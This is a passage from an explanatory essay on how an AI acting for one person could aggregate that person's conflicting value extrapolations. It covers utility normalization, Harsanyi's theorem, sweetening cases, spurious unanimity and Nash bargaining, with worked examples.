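They defend variance by a principle of *equal say*: theories that a person believes equally should have equal influence on what she does. Scaling by range violates this principle in their example of Sophie, who has 1% credence in a theory that forbids all lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. The absolutist theory puts almost every option at the top or bottom of its scale. If the two ranges are made equal, lying to a murderer at the door is as wrong on the first theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the second. So Sophie mustn't lie to save her family, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%, because a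 hundred-millionth of ten billion lives is a hundred lives, which is more than her family.

They also offer two formal arguments. The first treats a utility function over n options as a point in n-dimensional space, where each coordinate is one option's score. The functions that are indifferent among all the options lie on a line and have no influence on the decision. A function's distance from that line measures its influence. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, so equal influence means equal variance. The argument uses straight-line distance. If we instead measure distance by the largest gap in any one coordinate, the same argument supports equal ranges.

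The second argument uses the idea of voting power, meaning how much a tiny increase in a theory's weight improves the expected result by that theory's own standards. This is the same for all theories only if their variances are equal. If we count only the chance that the extra weight changes the decision, not how much the change matters, the argument leads to a third statistic, the average difference between two options. The three authors tentatively favour variance, the only method both arguments can support.

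*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a LessWrong post whose author worked on the question with the same three philosophers, is more pessimistic and says that their search for a principled method failed "in a certain sense". It also reports that, unless one theory dictates every choice, no normalization that avoids wasteful outcomes is independent of irrelevant alternatives, so an event like the choir closing can always change the result. Every normalization is also vulnerable to lying, but this matters less for Fred because the AI works out his extrapolations itself instead of relying on reports that could be exaggerated.

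Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise an objection to equal say that is stronger for extrapolations than for people. We can treat a person unfairly, but it's unclear how anyone could be unfair to a theory, or to one of the ways Fred's reflection might have gone. Suppose one course of reflection would leave him detached, with only faint preferences. Normalization would scale those preferences up until they counted as much as strong ones. If "faint" means something that we can compare across extrapolations, normalization misrepresents Fred's values. If it doesn't, normalization is only a convention, and another convention might lead to a different life for him.

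Several rules avoid the problem altogether.

| Rule | Needs a common scale | Uses plausibility weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dominance, unanimous improvement, maximality | no | no |
| E-admissibility over a finite set, or over all its averages | no | no |
| E-admissibility over only some averages | yes | as a range |
| Interval dominance, Gamma-maximin | yes | no |
| Highest weighted total | yes | yes |
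| Threshold on the total weight in favour | no | yes |

The third row differs from the second because rescaling moves the weights at which an option comes first, as it did with the student's newspaper job. An AI that looks only at weights between 0.3 and 0.7 would permit the job on one scale and forbid it on the other. (Nash bargaining, a method for dividing gains between two parties, needs no common scale either.)

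### Harsanyi's theorem

If weighting has all these problems, why would anyone insist on it? The main reason is Harsanyi's theorem, a version of which Levi used in his case for convexity. Suppose that every member of a group has a utility function of the von Neumann–Morgenstern kind, and that the group as a whole has one too. Suppose also that whenever all the members are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. Then the group's utility function must be

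U = w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ + … + wₙ·uₙ + b

for some fixed weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b.

The proof represents each lottery by the list of scores that the members give it. If two lotteries have the same list, every member is indifferent between them, so the group must give them the same score. The group's score therefore depends only on the list. If we mix two lotteries half and half, each member's score for the mixture is halfway between their scores for the two, and the group's score is likewise halfway between its own two scores. The same holds for any other proportions. A function of the list that preserves all mixtures has to be a weighted sum plus a constant.

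Alex Mennen applied the theorem to Yudkowsky's proposal in a LessWrong post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* (2013). Mennen replaces the condition about indifference with the condition that if every person prefers A to B, the AI does too, which is harder to reject. He also assumes that everyone prefers some option C to some option D. To recover Harsanyi's condition, suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B. Mix a tiny chance of C into A, and the same chance of D into B. Everyone prefers the first mixture, however tiny the chance, so the AI does too. By continuity, the AI can't prefer B to A. Swapping A and B shows that it can't prefer A to B either.

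Mennen uses this to argue against people who want the AI to care about equality as well as the sum. The student's original options illustrate the problem. Britain scores 1 and 0 on his two extrapolations, the village 0 and 1, and the old resistance job 0.4 on both. Suppose the AI gives each outcome the sum of its two scores minus the gap between them, and maximizes the expected value of that. Britain and the village both get 0 and the job gets 0.8, so the AI prefers the job to a fair toss between Britain and the village. But the toss has an expected score of 0.5 on both extrapolations and the job only 0.4, so the AI acts against a preference that both extrapolations share.

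The theorem carries over to one person if we read "member" as "extrapolation". An AI that ranks every pair of lotteries for Fred, meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and never overrules all his extrapolations at once must be maximizing a weighted sum of their utility functions. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, as Brandl (2020) points out in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*. Brandl describes a later result by Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens (1999), who add conditions on how the group's ranking should change when its members' preferences change. The only method that meets all the conditions is to scale each utility function to run from 0 to 1 and add the functions with equal weights.

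One of their conditions replaces Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which makes the group's ranking of two options depend only on how each member ranks those two. Brandl uses three options that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (α, α), like Britain, the village and the compromise, to show why Arrow's version is too strong. It would be reasonable to rank the compromise last when α is close to 0 and first when it's close to 1. The weaker condition allows this, but Arrow's forbids it because each member puts the compromise second whatever α is. So some axioms support scaling by range and others support scaling by variance, and a designer can't use Harsanyi to choose between them.

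### Giving up the complete ranking

A commenter told Mennen that the right response to disliking a theorem's conclusion is to ask which premise you reject. When values are indeterminate, the obvious premise to reject is that the AI ranks every pair of options.

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2012), in *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, work out what happens without it. They give each individual a set of possible utility functions and look for ways to combine these into a set for society. Their unanimity condition requires that if every function of every individual scores x at least as high as y, so does every function in society's set. Their independence condition requires that society's possible scores for x and y depend only on the individuals' possible scores for x and y. With at least three outcomes, the rules that meet both conditions are exactly those that replace Harsanyi's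 single list of weights with a set of lists. Society's set then contains the weighted sums for every list. They call such a rule "multi-utilitarian". If they also require that society has one utility function whenever every individual has just one, a single list of weights remains.

If we treat Fred's extrapolations as the individuals, the AI can keep a range of weights and prefer one option to another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. With w as the weight on cheesecake and the scores from the table above, the cheesecake supply scores w and the baking class scores 1 − 0.95w, so they tie when w is about 0.51. An AI whose range runs from 0.4 to 0.5 prefers the baking class. If its range runs from 0.4 to 0.6, it can't rank the two, but it still ranks the baking class above the choir and above doing nothing. A narrower range lets the AI rank more options, while a range that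 covers every weight makes it require unanimity again.

The result can also be applied with Fred as the only individual and his extrapolations as his set. Danan and colleagues find that society's values can be fully determinate only if the values of every individual who counts are determinate too. An AI that starts with only Fred's set and meets their conditions therefore ends up with rescaled copies of that set and the same indeterminacy.

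An AI that closes the gaps by using the set's centre of gravity as Fred's utility function breaks the independence condition, because the centre can shift when Fred's possible scores for other options change, even if his possible scores for x and y stay the same. The result doesn't apply to an AI that has plausibility weights from a source other than the set, because those weights add information that the set doesn't contain.

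### Letting the weights depend on the options

The other way out keeps the weights precise but lets them change from one choice to the next. *A fungibility theorem* (2013), another LessWrong post, argues against this with a theorem it credits to Stuart Armstrong. The post is about a person torn between several values, such as their own welfare, their family's welfare and the survival of civilization. Call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every value and better on one. If the person can randomize between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes

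c₁·v₁ + c₂·v₂ + … + cₙ·vₙ

where v₁ to vₙ are the policy's expected results on each value and c₁ to cₙ are constants that are never negative. The post concludes that people have reason to pick one such sum and stick to it. Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, this doesn't assume that the person already has a utility function.

Commenters objected that a policy differs from a procedure for choosing, which takes any menu of options and picks one. A procedure could pick a Pareto-optimal option from every menu but need different constants each time, so no single weighted sum would reproduce all its choices. Bargaining solutions work like this, and so does the narrow variance method that chose differently once the choir closed.

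The reply was that someone with expectations about future menus can judge the procedure as a single policy. Suppose Fred is equally likely to face either of two menus, with options written as the gains on his two extrapolations. The first menu offers (3, 0) or (0, 1), and the second offers (1, 0) or (0, 3). An AI that takes (0, 1) from the first menu weights the second extrapolation more than three times as heavily as the first. If it then takes (1, 0) from the second menu, it reverses those weights. Its expected gain is 0.5 on each extrapolation, while the opposite choices would have given 1.5 on each. Each choice was Pareto-optimal within its own menu, but the policy as a whole was worse on both extrapolations.

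This is a good argument for keeping the weights fixed, but it doesn't establish what they should be. The critics pointed out that if the AI applies its procedure once to choose a whole policy, the resulting constants depend on which menus it expects. Finding the constants requires running the procedure, which already settles the decision, so giving them to a machine that maximizes the sum only repeats the work. An addendum to the post concedes a related point from the commenter Wei Dai. Which weighted sums improve on a person's present policy depends on that person's beliefs, and it isn't clear whether to use the beliefs they hold now or held earlier.

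### Cut-offs and degrees of support

Rules between an unweighted set and a weighted total use the weights for only some purposes. The simplest drops every extrapolation whose weight is below a cut-off and requires the rest to agree. With a cut-off of 25%, the AI ignores the extrapolation with 20% weight, on which Fred would tire of cheesecake, and fills his life with cheesecake.

With this cut-off, the result depends on how finely we divide the extrapolations. Suppose the 80% is made up of four extrapolations with 20% each, which agree about cheesecake but differ about lemon tart. Then every extrapolation falls below the cut-off and none is left. It's safer to add up the weights of all the extrapolations that prefer an action to the default, and require the total to pass a threshold. Splitting an extrapolation into variants then doesn't change the result, because the variants' weights add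 up to the same total.

If the AI uses a threshold to compare every pair of options, its preferences can still form a cycle. The pizza eater's three rankings, if equally plausible, give two-thirds support to each preference in the cycle, so a threshold of two-thirds reproduces it. In a cycle of k options, any one ranking can agree with at most k − 1 of the k preferences, so the average support for these preferences is at most (k − 1)/k. A threshold of 80% therefore rules out cycles of four options but not of five. Comparing each option only with the default avoids cycles, but the AI must still choose among the options that pass.

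Jansen and colleagues measure support in a more graded way. One of their criteria lies between maximality and E-admissibility. Maximality allows an option to be defended with a different weighting against each rival, while E-admissibility requires one weighting that works against them all. Their criterion lets the weightings differ from rival to rival, but by no more than a chosen amount. They compare it to a politician who may combine several experts' opinions to defend a decision but can limit how far those experts disagree.

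Jansen and colleagues' worked example adds a second resistance job to the student's old options. Scored first for the war and then for his mother, Britain gets (1, 0), the village (0, 1), the first job (0.4, 0.4) and the second job (0.6, about 0.31). The weight on the war can be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. E-admissibility forbids both jobs and maximality permits both. The first job does at least as well as the second only at a weight of about 0.3, and at least as well as the village only from 0.6 upwards, so defending it against every alternative requires weights 0.3 apart. The second job does at least as well as Britain up to 0.44 and as the village from about 0.53, so it requires weights only about 0.09 apart. They suggest that the second job is therefore arguably the better of the two.

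Britain comes first at weights from 0.5 to 0.8, so their measure of the extent of an option's E-admissibility gives it 0.3. The village comes first from 0.3 to 0.5, so it gets 0.2. They take this as an argument for Britain. With three or more extrapolations, the weights that support an option may form a long, thin region, whose greatest length would exaggerate the option's support. They therefore add a second measure, based on the largest regular block that fits inside the region.

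These measures treat equal stretches of weight as equally important, which is a judgment about plausibility. When only two options come first anywhere in the range, as here, the one with the larger extent is the one that wins at the midpoint, so choosing Britain for its larger extent gives the same result as maximizing a weighted total with a weight of 0.55 on the war. The extents also depend on the scale, so an AI that uses them to choose needs both a scale and a view about the weights, even if nobody has written either down.

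### Discarded evidence and invented numbers

Defenders of weights object that an unweighted set of extrapolations discards evidence. Whoever decides which extrapolations are admissible has already judged their plausibility, and it would be strange if we could tell plausible from implausible but never more plausible from less. An unweighted set also lets small changes of opinion cause large changes in behaviour. An extrapolation that barely qualifies can block an action on its own, but if we come to think it very slightly less plausible, it has no influence at all.

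Critics of weights ask where the numbers come from. Suppose the AI simulates Fred's reflection a thousand times and 800 runs end in a passion for cheesecake. This is evidence about where he would end up, given how the AI chose the runs. But if it had started half of them with a book on nutrition, the count might have been 500, and nothing about Fred determines how many should start that way. So the 80% is a measurement of something unknown as long as the AI keeps to one idealization procedure, but it is arbitrary as a way to decide between procedures, because there Fred's values are indeterminate.

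The critics are right about precise weights, but the AI doesn't need them. It can try every weight that the evidence leaves open, as the multi-utilitarian rule does, and act only if the answer stays the same. Any weight on cheesecake from 0.4 to 0.5 favours the baking class, so the AI doesn't have to choose 0.45. If the answer changes within the range, the AI's evidence isn't enough to decide. Using a bare set of extrapolations, without weights, would discard information the AI has.

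The common scale is harder to defend than the weights. More simulations could narrow the range of weights, at least within one procedure, but it's hard to see what observation of Fred would show how much his love of cheesecake on one extrapolation counts against his boredom with it on another. The thresholds on total weight are attractive because they use the evidence about plausibility without needing a common scale.

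Thresholds on weight ignore how much is at stake. If 95% of the weight mildly favours an action and Fred would find the result unbearable on the other 5%, a 95% threshold lets the AI go ahead. Yudkowsky wanted strong disagreement to count for more than that. One fix is to block an action if, on any extrapolation, whatever its weight, Fred would accept a 1% risk of death to avoid the result. This test uses only his preferences among gambles on one extrapolation at a time. It does assume that death is about equally bad for him on all of them, so it still relies on a common scale. But the scale is rough, and an error of a factor of two would matter only for objections close to the cutoff.

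## A coin toss and two boxes: agreement about gambles

An AI rarely knows exactly where an action will lead, so "every extrapolation agrees" can mean two things. The extrapolations may agree that the action is a good gamble, or they may agree about each result it could have. In *Take the sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare describes a choice where they can agree about the gamble but not about each result.

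Hare has no preference between two items, A and B, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't change that. Someone tosses a coin to decide which item goes in the left box and which in the right, without letting him see. They then add a dollar to the right box while he watches, and let him take one box home. He may obviously take the right box, but it's less obvious whether taking the left would be irrational.

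Suppose the student faces the same choice, and the AI can give him one of two sealed envelopes. One contains papers for Britain, and the other contains the lease on the village house where he could look after his mother. A coin toss decided which contents went in which envelope. A banknote, worth 0.01 to him on either extrapolation, is clipped to the right-hand envelope.

| Envelope and coin | He puts the war first | He puts his mother first |
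| --- | --- | --- |
| Right, heads: Britain and the banknote | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Right, tails: the village and the banknote | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Left, heads: the village | 0 | 1 |
| Left, tails: Britain | 1 | 0 |

The right envelope is worth 0.51 on both extrapolations and the left is worth 0.5, so the right one is better on both. But if the coin landed heads, the student who puts his mother first would rather have the left envelope, and if it landed tails, the student who puts the war first would. So however the coin landed, the contents of the right envelope are not better on both extrapolations.

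An AI that applies unanimity to whole gambles compares expected utilities and gives him the right-hand envelope. An AI that applies unanimity state by state checks for agreement separately for heads and for tails, and finds none. If he is about to receive the left-hand envelope, this AI won't swap it for the right-hand one.

The difference matters more if the AI can also do nothing, which scores 0.3 on both extrapolations. Either envelope is worth about 0.5 on both, so the AI that compares whole gambles gives him one. The AI that compares results leaves him alone, because whatever is inside, he will end up with about 0 on one of his extrapolations. The toss between Britain and the village also beat the old resistance job only because the gamble was judged as a whole. The toss was better than the job on both extrapolations, but neither of its possible results was.

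A rule that required agreement in every state would stop an AI from doing almost anything useful. Suppose a medicine cures the student's pneumonia 999 times in 1000 and makes him worse once. Both extrapolations rank taking it above refusing it, although in the unlucky case both would rank refusing it higher. Philosophers who favour state-by-state reasoning therefore use it more narrowly, to argue that taking the left box is *permissible*.

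### Must he take the banknote?

Hare sees good arguments on both sides, and *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield) discusses them. If the chooser could look inside the boxes, he would have no preference between them, and it seems permissible to defer to a better-informed version of himself. On the other hand, the dollar is a reason to take the right box, and he knows of no reason to take the left one.

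He also compares the choice with a simpler one, in which a coin toss decides whether A or B goes into a single box and he can take the box with or without a dollar. Clearly he should take the dollar. In both games, he chooses between even odds of A and B with a dollar added and the same odds without it. If only the prizes and their odds matter, he must take the right box in the original game too.

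Hare develops a theory for each side. Deferentialism permits either box. Prospectism permits an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent way of filling the gaps in the chooser's preferences, so it forbids the left box. Prospectism is E-admissibility applied to the possible completions of a person's preferences, and Hare leans towards it.

Bales and colleagues reject prospectism and defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits any action whose result is no worse than that of any alternative in every state of the world. In the one-box game, taking the dollar gives a better result whichever item is in the box. In the two-box game, you have no preference between the results whichever way the coin landed, so Competitiveness permits you to choose either box.

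They also attack the argument that counts the dollar as a reason. After a fire, a charity lets you choose one of two boxes. A coin toss decides which box gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. The right box also has a dollar. If the suit-shop voucher is in the right box, the charity adds a free suit to both boxes. You can't rank the two vouchers, but casual clothes together with a suit would be far better than any other outcome. Only the left box can give you that combination, so you should take it. But if you list the chances separately, each box gives you the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right box has the dollar.

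This is a good objection to counting reasons one at a time. It doesn't apply to an AI that uses a set of utility functions, because each function scores a whole outcome, such as having both the casual clothes and the suit. If that combination is valuable enough, every function ranks the left box higher.

Their other objection is about odds. In the one-box game, you should take the dollar even if A goes in only when a die lands on six. But if a die decides the contents of the two boxes, prospectism no longer requires you to take the right box. In the student's case, suppose Britain is in the right envelope only if a die landed on six. To the student who puts the war first, the right envelope is then worth about 0.18 and the left 0.83, and his extrapolations disagree. With a banknote worth 0.01, both extrapolations favour the right envelope only if the chance that it contains Britain is between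 49.5% and 50.5%.

Bales and colleagues see this sensitivity as a sign that prospectism doesn't capture why we take the dollar in the one-box game. The sensitivity makes sense for extrapolations, because once the odds are uneven, one version of the student has something important to lose. But an AI can find agreement where there is none if its estimate of the odds is off by a single percentage point.

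### Certain that neither is better

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, gives a more general argument against unanimity over gambles. In the example, you can give money either to a free meals programme or to a school arts programme, and you know that neither is better than the other. One programme's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but you have forgotten which is which. If you drive east, you can also give a lift to a traveller with a heavy suitcase.

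Take any value function in the set. Let x be the value it gives to funding the meals and y the value it gives to funding the arts, and let the lift add r to the first or s to the second. Then the expected values are

East: ½(x + r) + ½(y + s)  West: ½x + ½y

Since r and s are both positive, every function favours going east. But Schoenfield points out that the lift is too small to make either programme better than the other, so you are certain that going east will turn out neither better nor worse than going west. She defends a principle called LINK, which says that you aren't required to choose either option when you are certain that neither will bring about more value. In her view, expected value matters only as a guide to value, and a theory that requires going east has an "expected-value fetish". She concludes that a theory for sets of value functions shouldn't include unanimity over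 gambles, although every theory endorsed at the time included it.

If the student's values are merely unknown, one column of his table is correct, and one envelope holds a prize that is much better for him than the other. LINK then doesn't apply, because the AI isn't certain that neither envelope is better. It knows that one is, but not which. The right-hand envelope's expected value is 0.01 higher whichever column is correct, so the AI should give him that one.

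If his values are indeterminate in Broome's sense, each way of making them precise makes one envelope better, but different ways favor different envelopes. Schoenfield doubts that this view helps, asking how it could be determinately true that you ought to go east when you are certain that neither option is determinately better. A supervaluationist can answer that "east has the higher expected value" is determinately true because it is true on every way of making the values precise. LINK is most persuasive if, as Schoenfield assumes, the prizes are on a par in Chang's sense, meaning that definitely neither is better and they are not equal.

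Even then, deferring to your informed self is less reliable than it sounds. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, imagine two gambles that offer the same prize, one with a bonus on heads and the other with the same bonus on tails. You know that your informed self will prefer one of them, but you should be indifferent now. If you can instead bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, your informed self is sure to prefer one of the bets to not betting, but it may still be irrational to bet.

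Bales and colleagues also find it plausible that you must choose an option that is never worse than the alternatives and is sometimes better. Francis and Gustafsson show that this stronger principle leads in a circle. Suppose the student draws one of three equally likely cards:

| Gamble | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | Britain and the banknote | the village | Britain |
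| Q | Britain | Britain and the banknote | the village |
| R | the village | Britain | Britain and the banknote |

P is better than Q on card 1, and he has no preference between them on the other two cards. In the same way, Q is better than R on card 2, and R is better than P on card 3. But the three gambles offer the same prizes at the same odds, and each of his extrapolations gives all three the same score.

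Francis and Gustafsson then argue directly for taking the bonus. They assume that preferences are transitive and that we can ignore any state in which two gambles have the same result, which is the sure-thing principle. They also assume that the position of the prizes doesn't matter when one prize is at least as good as the other in every way the person cares about. The student should be indifferent, for example, between a toss that gives him Britain on heads and prison on tails and one that gives him prison on heads and Britain on tails. The same is true of the village and prison. Now consider four more gambles on the cards:

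| Gamble | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G₁ | Britain | the village | prison |
| G₂ | prison | the village | Britain |
| G₃ | the village | prison | Britain |
| G₄ | the village | Britain | prison |

Moving from G₁ to G₂ swaps Britain and prison on cards 1 and 3 and leaves card 2 alone, so he should be indifferent between the two. Moving to G₃ swaps the village and prison, and moving to G₄ swaps Britain and prison again, so by transitivity he should be indifferent between G₁ and G₄. Both give him prison on card 3, so we can ignore that card. On the other two cards, G₄ is G₁ with Britain and the village swapped. So he shouldn't care which envelope contains Britain when neither has a banknote. Adding the banknote to one envelope improves it whichever prize it contains, so he should take that envelope.

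Ralf Bader reaches the same conclusion in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). Under stochastic dominance, the principle named in both titles, one gamble is better than another if it gives you at least as high a chance of getting something at least as good as each possible outcome, and a higher chance for at least one outcome. The three assumptions in Francis and Gustafsson's proof are hard for an AI with a set of utility functions to reject, because expected utility under any function in the set satisfies all three.

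### The dominance argument against incomplete preferences

In *Share the Sugar* (2024), Tarsney, Lederman and Spears use a related conflict to argue that incomparable options don't exist. Their argument uses Negative Dominance, the principle that one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. This is weaker than state-by-state reasoning because it compares outcomes across states. It doesn't rule out taking the right envelope, since Britain with the banknote is better than Britain without it.

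Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and a coin toss determines which of these lives two people will have.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | first person an artist, second a banker | first person a banker, second an artist |
| 2 | both artists, the first with a slightly better life | both bankers |

In both lotteries, each person has an even chance of either life, but in Lottery 2 the first person's life as an artist would be slightly better. Lottery 2 thus gives one person a better prospect and the other an equally good one, so a principle called Personal Good implies that it is better overall. But one artist and one banker are incomparable with two artists and with two bankers, and the slight improvement doesn't change this. So no outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any outcome of Lottery 1, and Negative Dominance implies that Lottery 2 is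 not better. Tarsney and colleagues avoid the contradiction by denying that the two lives are incomparable. They extend the argument to whole populations and to the choice between existing and never existing.

We can test the argument with two ways of valuing lives. An artist's life scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and a banker's life scores the reverse. The improvement adds 0.01 on both, and we add up the two people's scores. Lottery 1 gives a total of 1 on both valuations, however the coin lands. Lottery 2 gives 2.01 on the first valuation and 0.01 on the second if the coin lands heads, and 0 and 2 if it lands tails, which averages 1.005 on each. Lottery 2 is better on both valuations, although neither of its outcomes scores above 1 on both. A set of utility functions therefore satisfies Personal Good but violates Negative Dominance.

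The conflict also arises for one person. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Lederman considers someone who cares about two things and prefers neither a change of (4, −2) nor one of (−2, 4) to the status quo. If these are the student's gains on his two extrapolations, an even chance of the two changes has an expected gain of +1 on both, so an AI that looks at whole gambles would take it. Lederman shows that, given natural constraints on incomplete preferences, Negative Dominance conflicts with the independence axiom, and he develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence. An AI that used this theory could not score gambles with a set of expected utilities.

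Tarsney and colleagues also consider rejecting Personal Good, as Bader told them he would. Egalitarians already have a reason to reject it, because it ignores equality between the lives people actually end up with. It's also unclear whether a person benefits from a chance of a better life that they never get. But Tarsney and colleagues don't think either reason is specially connected to incomparability.

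They think believers in incomparability would more naturally reject Negative Dominance, especially if they take incomparability to be indeterminacy between complete rankings. They suggest replacing it with a weaker principle, which requires that *on every admissible way of completing the ranking* some outcome of the better lottery is better than some outcome of the other. Lottery 2 meets this requirement in the example, because two artists are better than a mixed pair on the first valuation and two bankers are better than a mixed pair on the second. But anyone who rejects Negative Dominance must also reject the views of Schoenfield and of Bales and colleagues, whose state-by-state principles imply Negative Dominance.

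Negative Dominance and Personal Good can also conflict without any incomparability, if populations can be arbitrarily large. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery in which everyone who might exist has a two-thirds chance of a good life if they exist, but total welfare is certain to be negative because people with bad lives always outnumber people with good lives by one. A second lottery swaps the good and bad lives, so everyone's chances are worse but the total is certain to be positive. One of the principles must fail here, which weakens the case for using both to rule out incomparability.

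Francis and Gustafsson give a more everyday counterexample to Negative Dominance. A new employee can choose a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, or an even chance of either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holidays linearly should prefer the certain package. But they might be unable to rank it against either package in the gamble. In reply to Schoenfield's charge of a fetish, Francis and Gustafsson accuse defenders of Negative Dominance of an "overall-ranking fetish", on the grounds that these defenders care about how outcomes rank overall and not about the money and holidays that make them good.

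This reply is convincing, so the dominance argument doesn't force the AI to replace the student's extrapolations with one ranking. But the principle may still be useful as a limit on an AI's actions. An AI could depart from the default only if doing so had a higher expected value according to every extrapolation *and* at least one possible result was better than the default according to all of them. This would allow the pneumonia medicine and the choice of the right envelope over the left, but it would stop the AI from tossing a coin between Britain and the village when doing nothing scores 0.3.

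But the brake is easy to get around. If the AI adds a 1% chance of the old resistance job to the toss, one possible result is better than the default on both extrapolations, and the gamble passes. The brake would also stop the AI from exchanging the salary gamble for the certain package if the gamble were the default. Any rule for incomplete preferences seems to have some drawback of this kind. Ryan Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* describes a handful of plausible constraints that no decision theory for such preferences can satisfy together.

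### Agreement for opposite reasons

So far, the extrapolations have had the same beliefs about the coin. If their beliefs differ, unanimity over gambles can go wrong in a different way.

Suppose the AI can pledge the student to a sabotage network that will call him up if the Allies land within a year. Until then, he has to stay at home with his mother and do nothing else for the war. Compared with the default, if the Allies land, the pledge is worth +1 to the student who puts the war first and −1 to the student who puts his mother first. If they don't land, these values are reversed. One course of reflection has left him 90% confident of a landing, and the other has left him 10% confident.

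| | Chance of a landing | Expected gain from the pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He puts the war first | 90% | 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 |
| He puts his mother first | 10% | 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 |

Both extrapolations strongly favour the pledge, but only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the landing. If both gave the landing the same probability p, the pledge would be worth 2p − 1 to the first and 1 − 2p to the second. These sum to zero, so the two could not both expect to gain.

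The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin named this *spurious unanimity* in a 2005 working paper, later published as *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015). The Pareto principle says that if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, society should too. Mongin objects that it treats agreement for incompatible reasons the same as agreement for shared reasons. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war when both are confident. It also credits him with impossibility results for groups whose beliefs differ, which are related to the 1989 theorem on averaging beliefs and values.

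The AI can avoid the false agreement about the pledge the way it avoided that theorem, by using its own estimate of the chance of a landing in both extrapolations. If it thinks a landing is 90% likely, the pledge is worth +0.8 on one extrapolation and −0.8 on the other, so the AI leaves the student alone. It can do this because extrapolation is supposed to give the student better information, just as Fred's friend ignores Fred's guess about which box contains the diamond.

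Giving the versions the same beliefs can also reveal agreement. Suppose both versions of the student want to move his mother away from the bombing, but one expects bombs in the north and the other in the south. They disagree about where to send her until the AI gives them the same forecast.

If the AI can only say that the chance of a landing is between 30% and 70%, it has to test each probability in that range on both extrapolations. The pledge then fails, as it should. If the AI let each extrapolation use the probability that gave it the highest expected gain, the student who puts the war first could use 70% and the one who puts his mother first could use 30%. Each would expect to gain 0.4, and the two would again falsely agree.

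The AI has a harder time supplying a shared estimate when it can't settle the disputed belief with evidence. For example, the two versions of the student might differ about whether God will hold him to a vow he made to his mother. If the AI inserted its own probability, it would be deciding a question that his reflection was supposed to answer. It could treat the two beliefs as part of what makes the extrapolations different, but then it couldn't rule out agreement that depends on them.

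Shared beliefs also don't change the agreement about the toss between Britain and the village. Both extrapolations assign even odds, and both value the toss at 0.2 more than the default. Each favors the toss for the chance of the result that the other disfavors. Neither relies on a mistake, so this agreement is better founded than the one about the pledge, but it's closer to a bargain than to a shared view of what would be good for him.

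Giving both extrapolations the AI's beliefs also removes a possible warning. Suppose the AI wrongly thinks the sabotage network is safe, when the police have already infiltrated it. If each extrapolation formed its own view of the network, one might object. Because they share the AI's beliefs, both will repeat its error, and the AI may mistake their agreement for evidence that the plan is sound.

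## Two issues settled together: bargaining among one person's extrapolations

An AI looking after the student could do many things for him, and the extrapolations of his values may agree on a combination of these actions while disagreeing about each one.

Suppose the AI can do two things. It can let the resistance hide a radio in his attic (call this P), which helps the war effort but puts his mother in a little danger. It can also spend his savings on weekly visits from a doctor (Q), which helps his mother but uses up money he might have given to the resistance. The scores are gains over doing nothing.

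| What the AI does | He puts the war first | He puts his mother first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radio only (P) | 5 | −1 |
| Doctor only (Q) | −1 | 5 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

An AI that acts only on unanimous improvements rejects the radio, because that option is worse than doing nothing on the extrapolation that puts the student's mother first. It also rejects the doctor, because that option is worse than doing nothing on the extrapolation that puts the war first. But if it treats the two as one decision, it does both, because doing both beats doing nothing by 4 on each extrapolation. The student's values are the same either way, so whether an action is an improvement on every extrapolation depends on which decisions the AI takes together, as well as on the default.

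Like any unanimous improvement, the package doesn't need a common scale. Each version of the student only has to gain more from the thing he wants than he loses from the other. The example assumes that the scores for the two actions can simply be added. If the doctor might find the radio and talk, doing both could be worse than doing nothing.

Grouping can also let in actions that shouldn't pass. Suppose the AI could get the household a sack of coal, worth 3 on both extrapolations, and could burn the student's false papers, worth −2 to the war-first student and 5 to the mother-first one. Together these are worth 1 and 8, so both extrapolations favor the bundle. But the war-first student could have had the coal anyway, so he has lost his papers and gained nothing in return. The AI can avoid this by first doing everything that passes by itself, and then looking for packages among what is left.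 It then gets the coal and leaves the papers alone, and the radio and the doctor still pass as a pair.

### Multiplying the gains

There may be several packages that every extrapolation prefers to nothing, and the AI then has to pick one. The mathematician John Nash studied this problem in 1950 for two people who can both gain from a deal but prefer different deals. His solution has three steps.

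First, fix the *disagreement point* d, which is what happens if they make no deal. Next, throw out every option that leaves either party worse off than d. Finally, choose the option a with the highest product of gains:

(u₁(a) − u₁(d)) · (u₂(a) − u₂(d))

If d is doing nothing, the second step eliminates both the radio alone and the doctor alone. Doing both scores 4 × 4 = 16 and doing nothing scores 0, so the AI does both. A lottery doesn't raise the product. If the AI always hid the radio but skipped the doctor with probability t, the product would be (4 + t)(4 − 5t) = 16 − 16t − 5t², which is below 16 for any positive t. Skipping the radio with probability t instead gives the same product, with the columns swapped.

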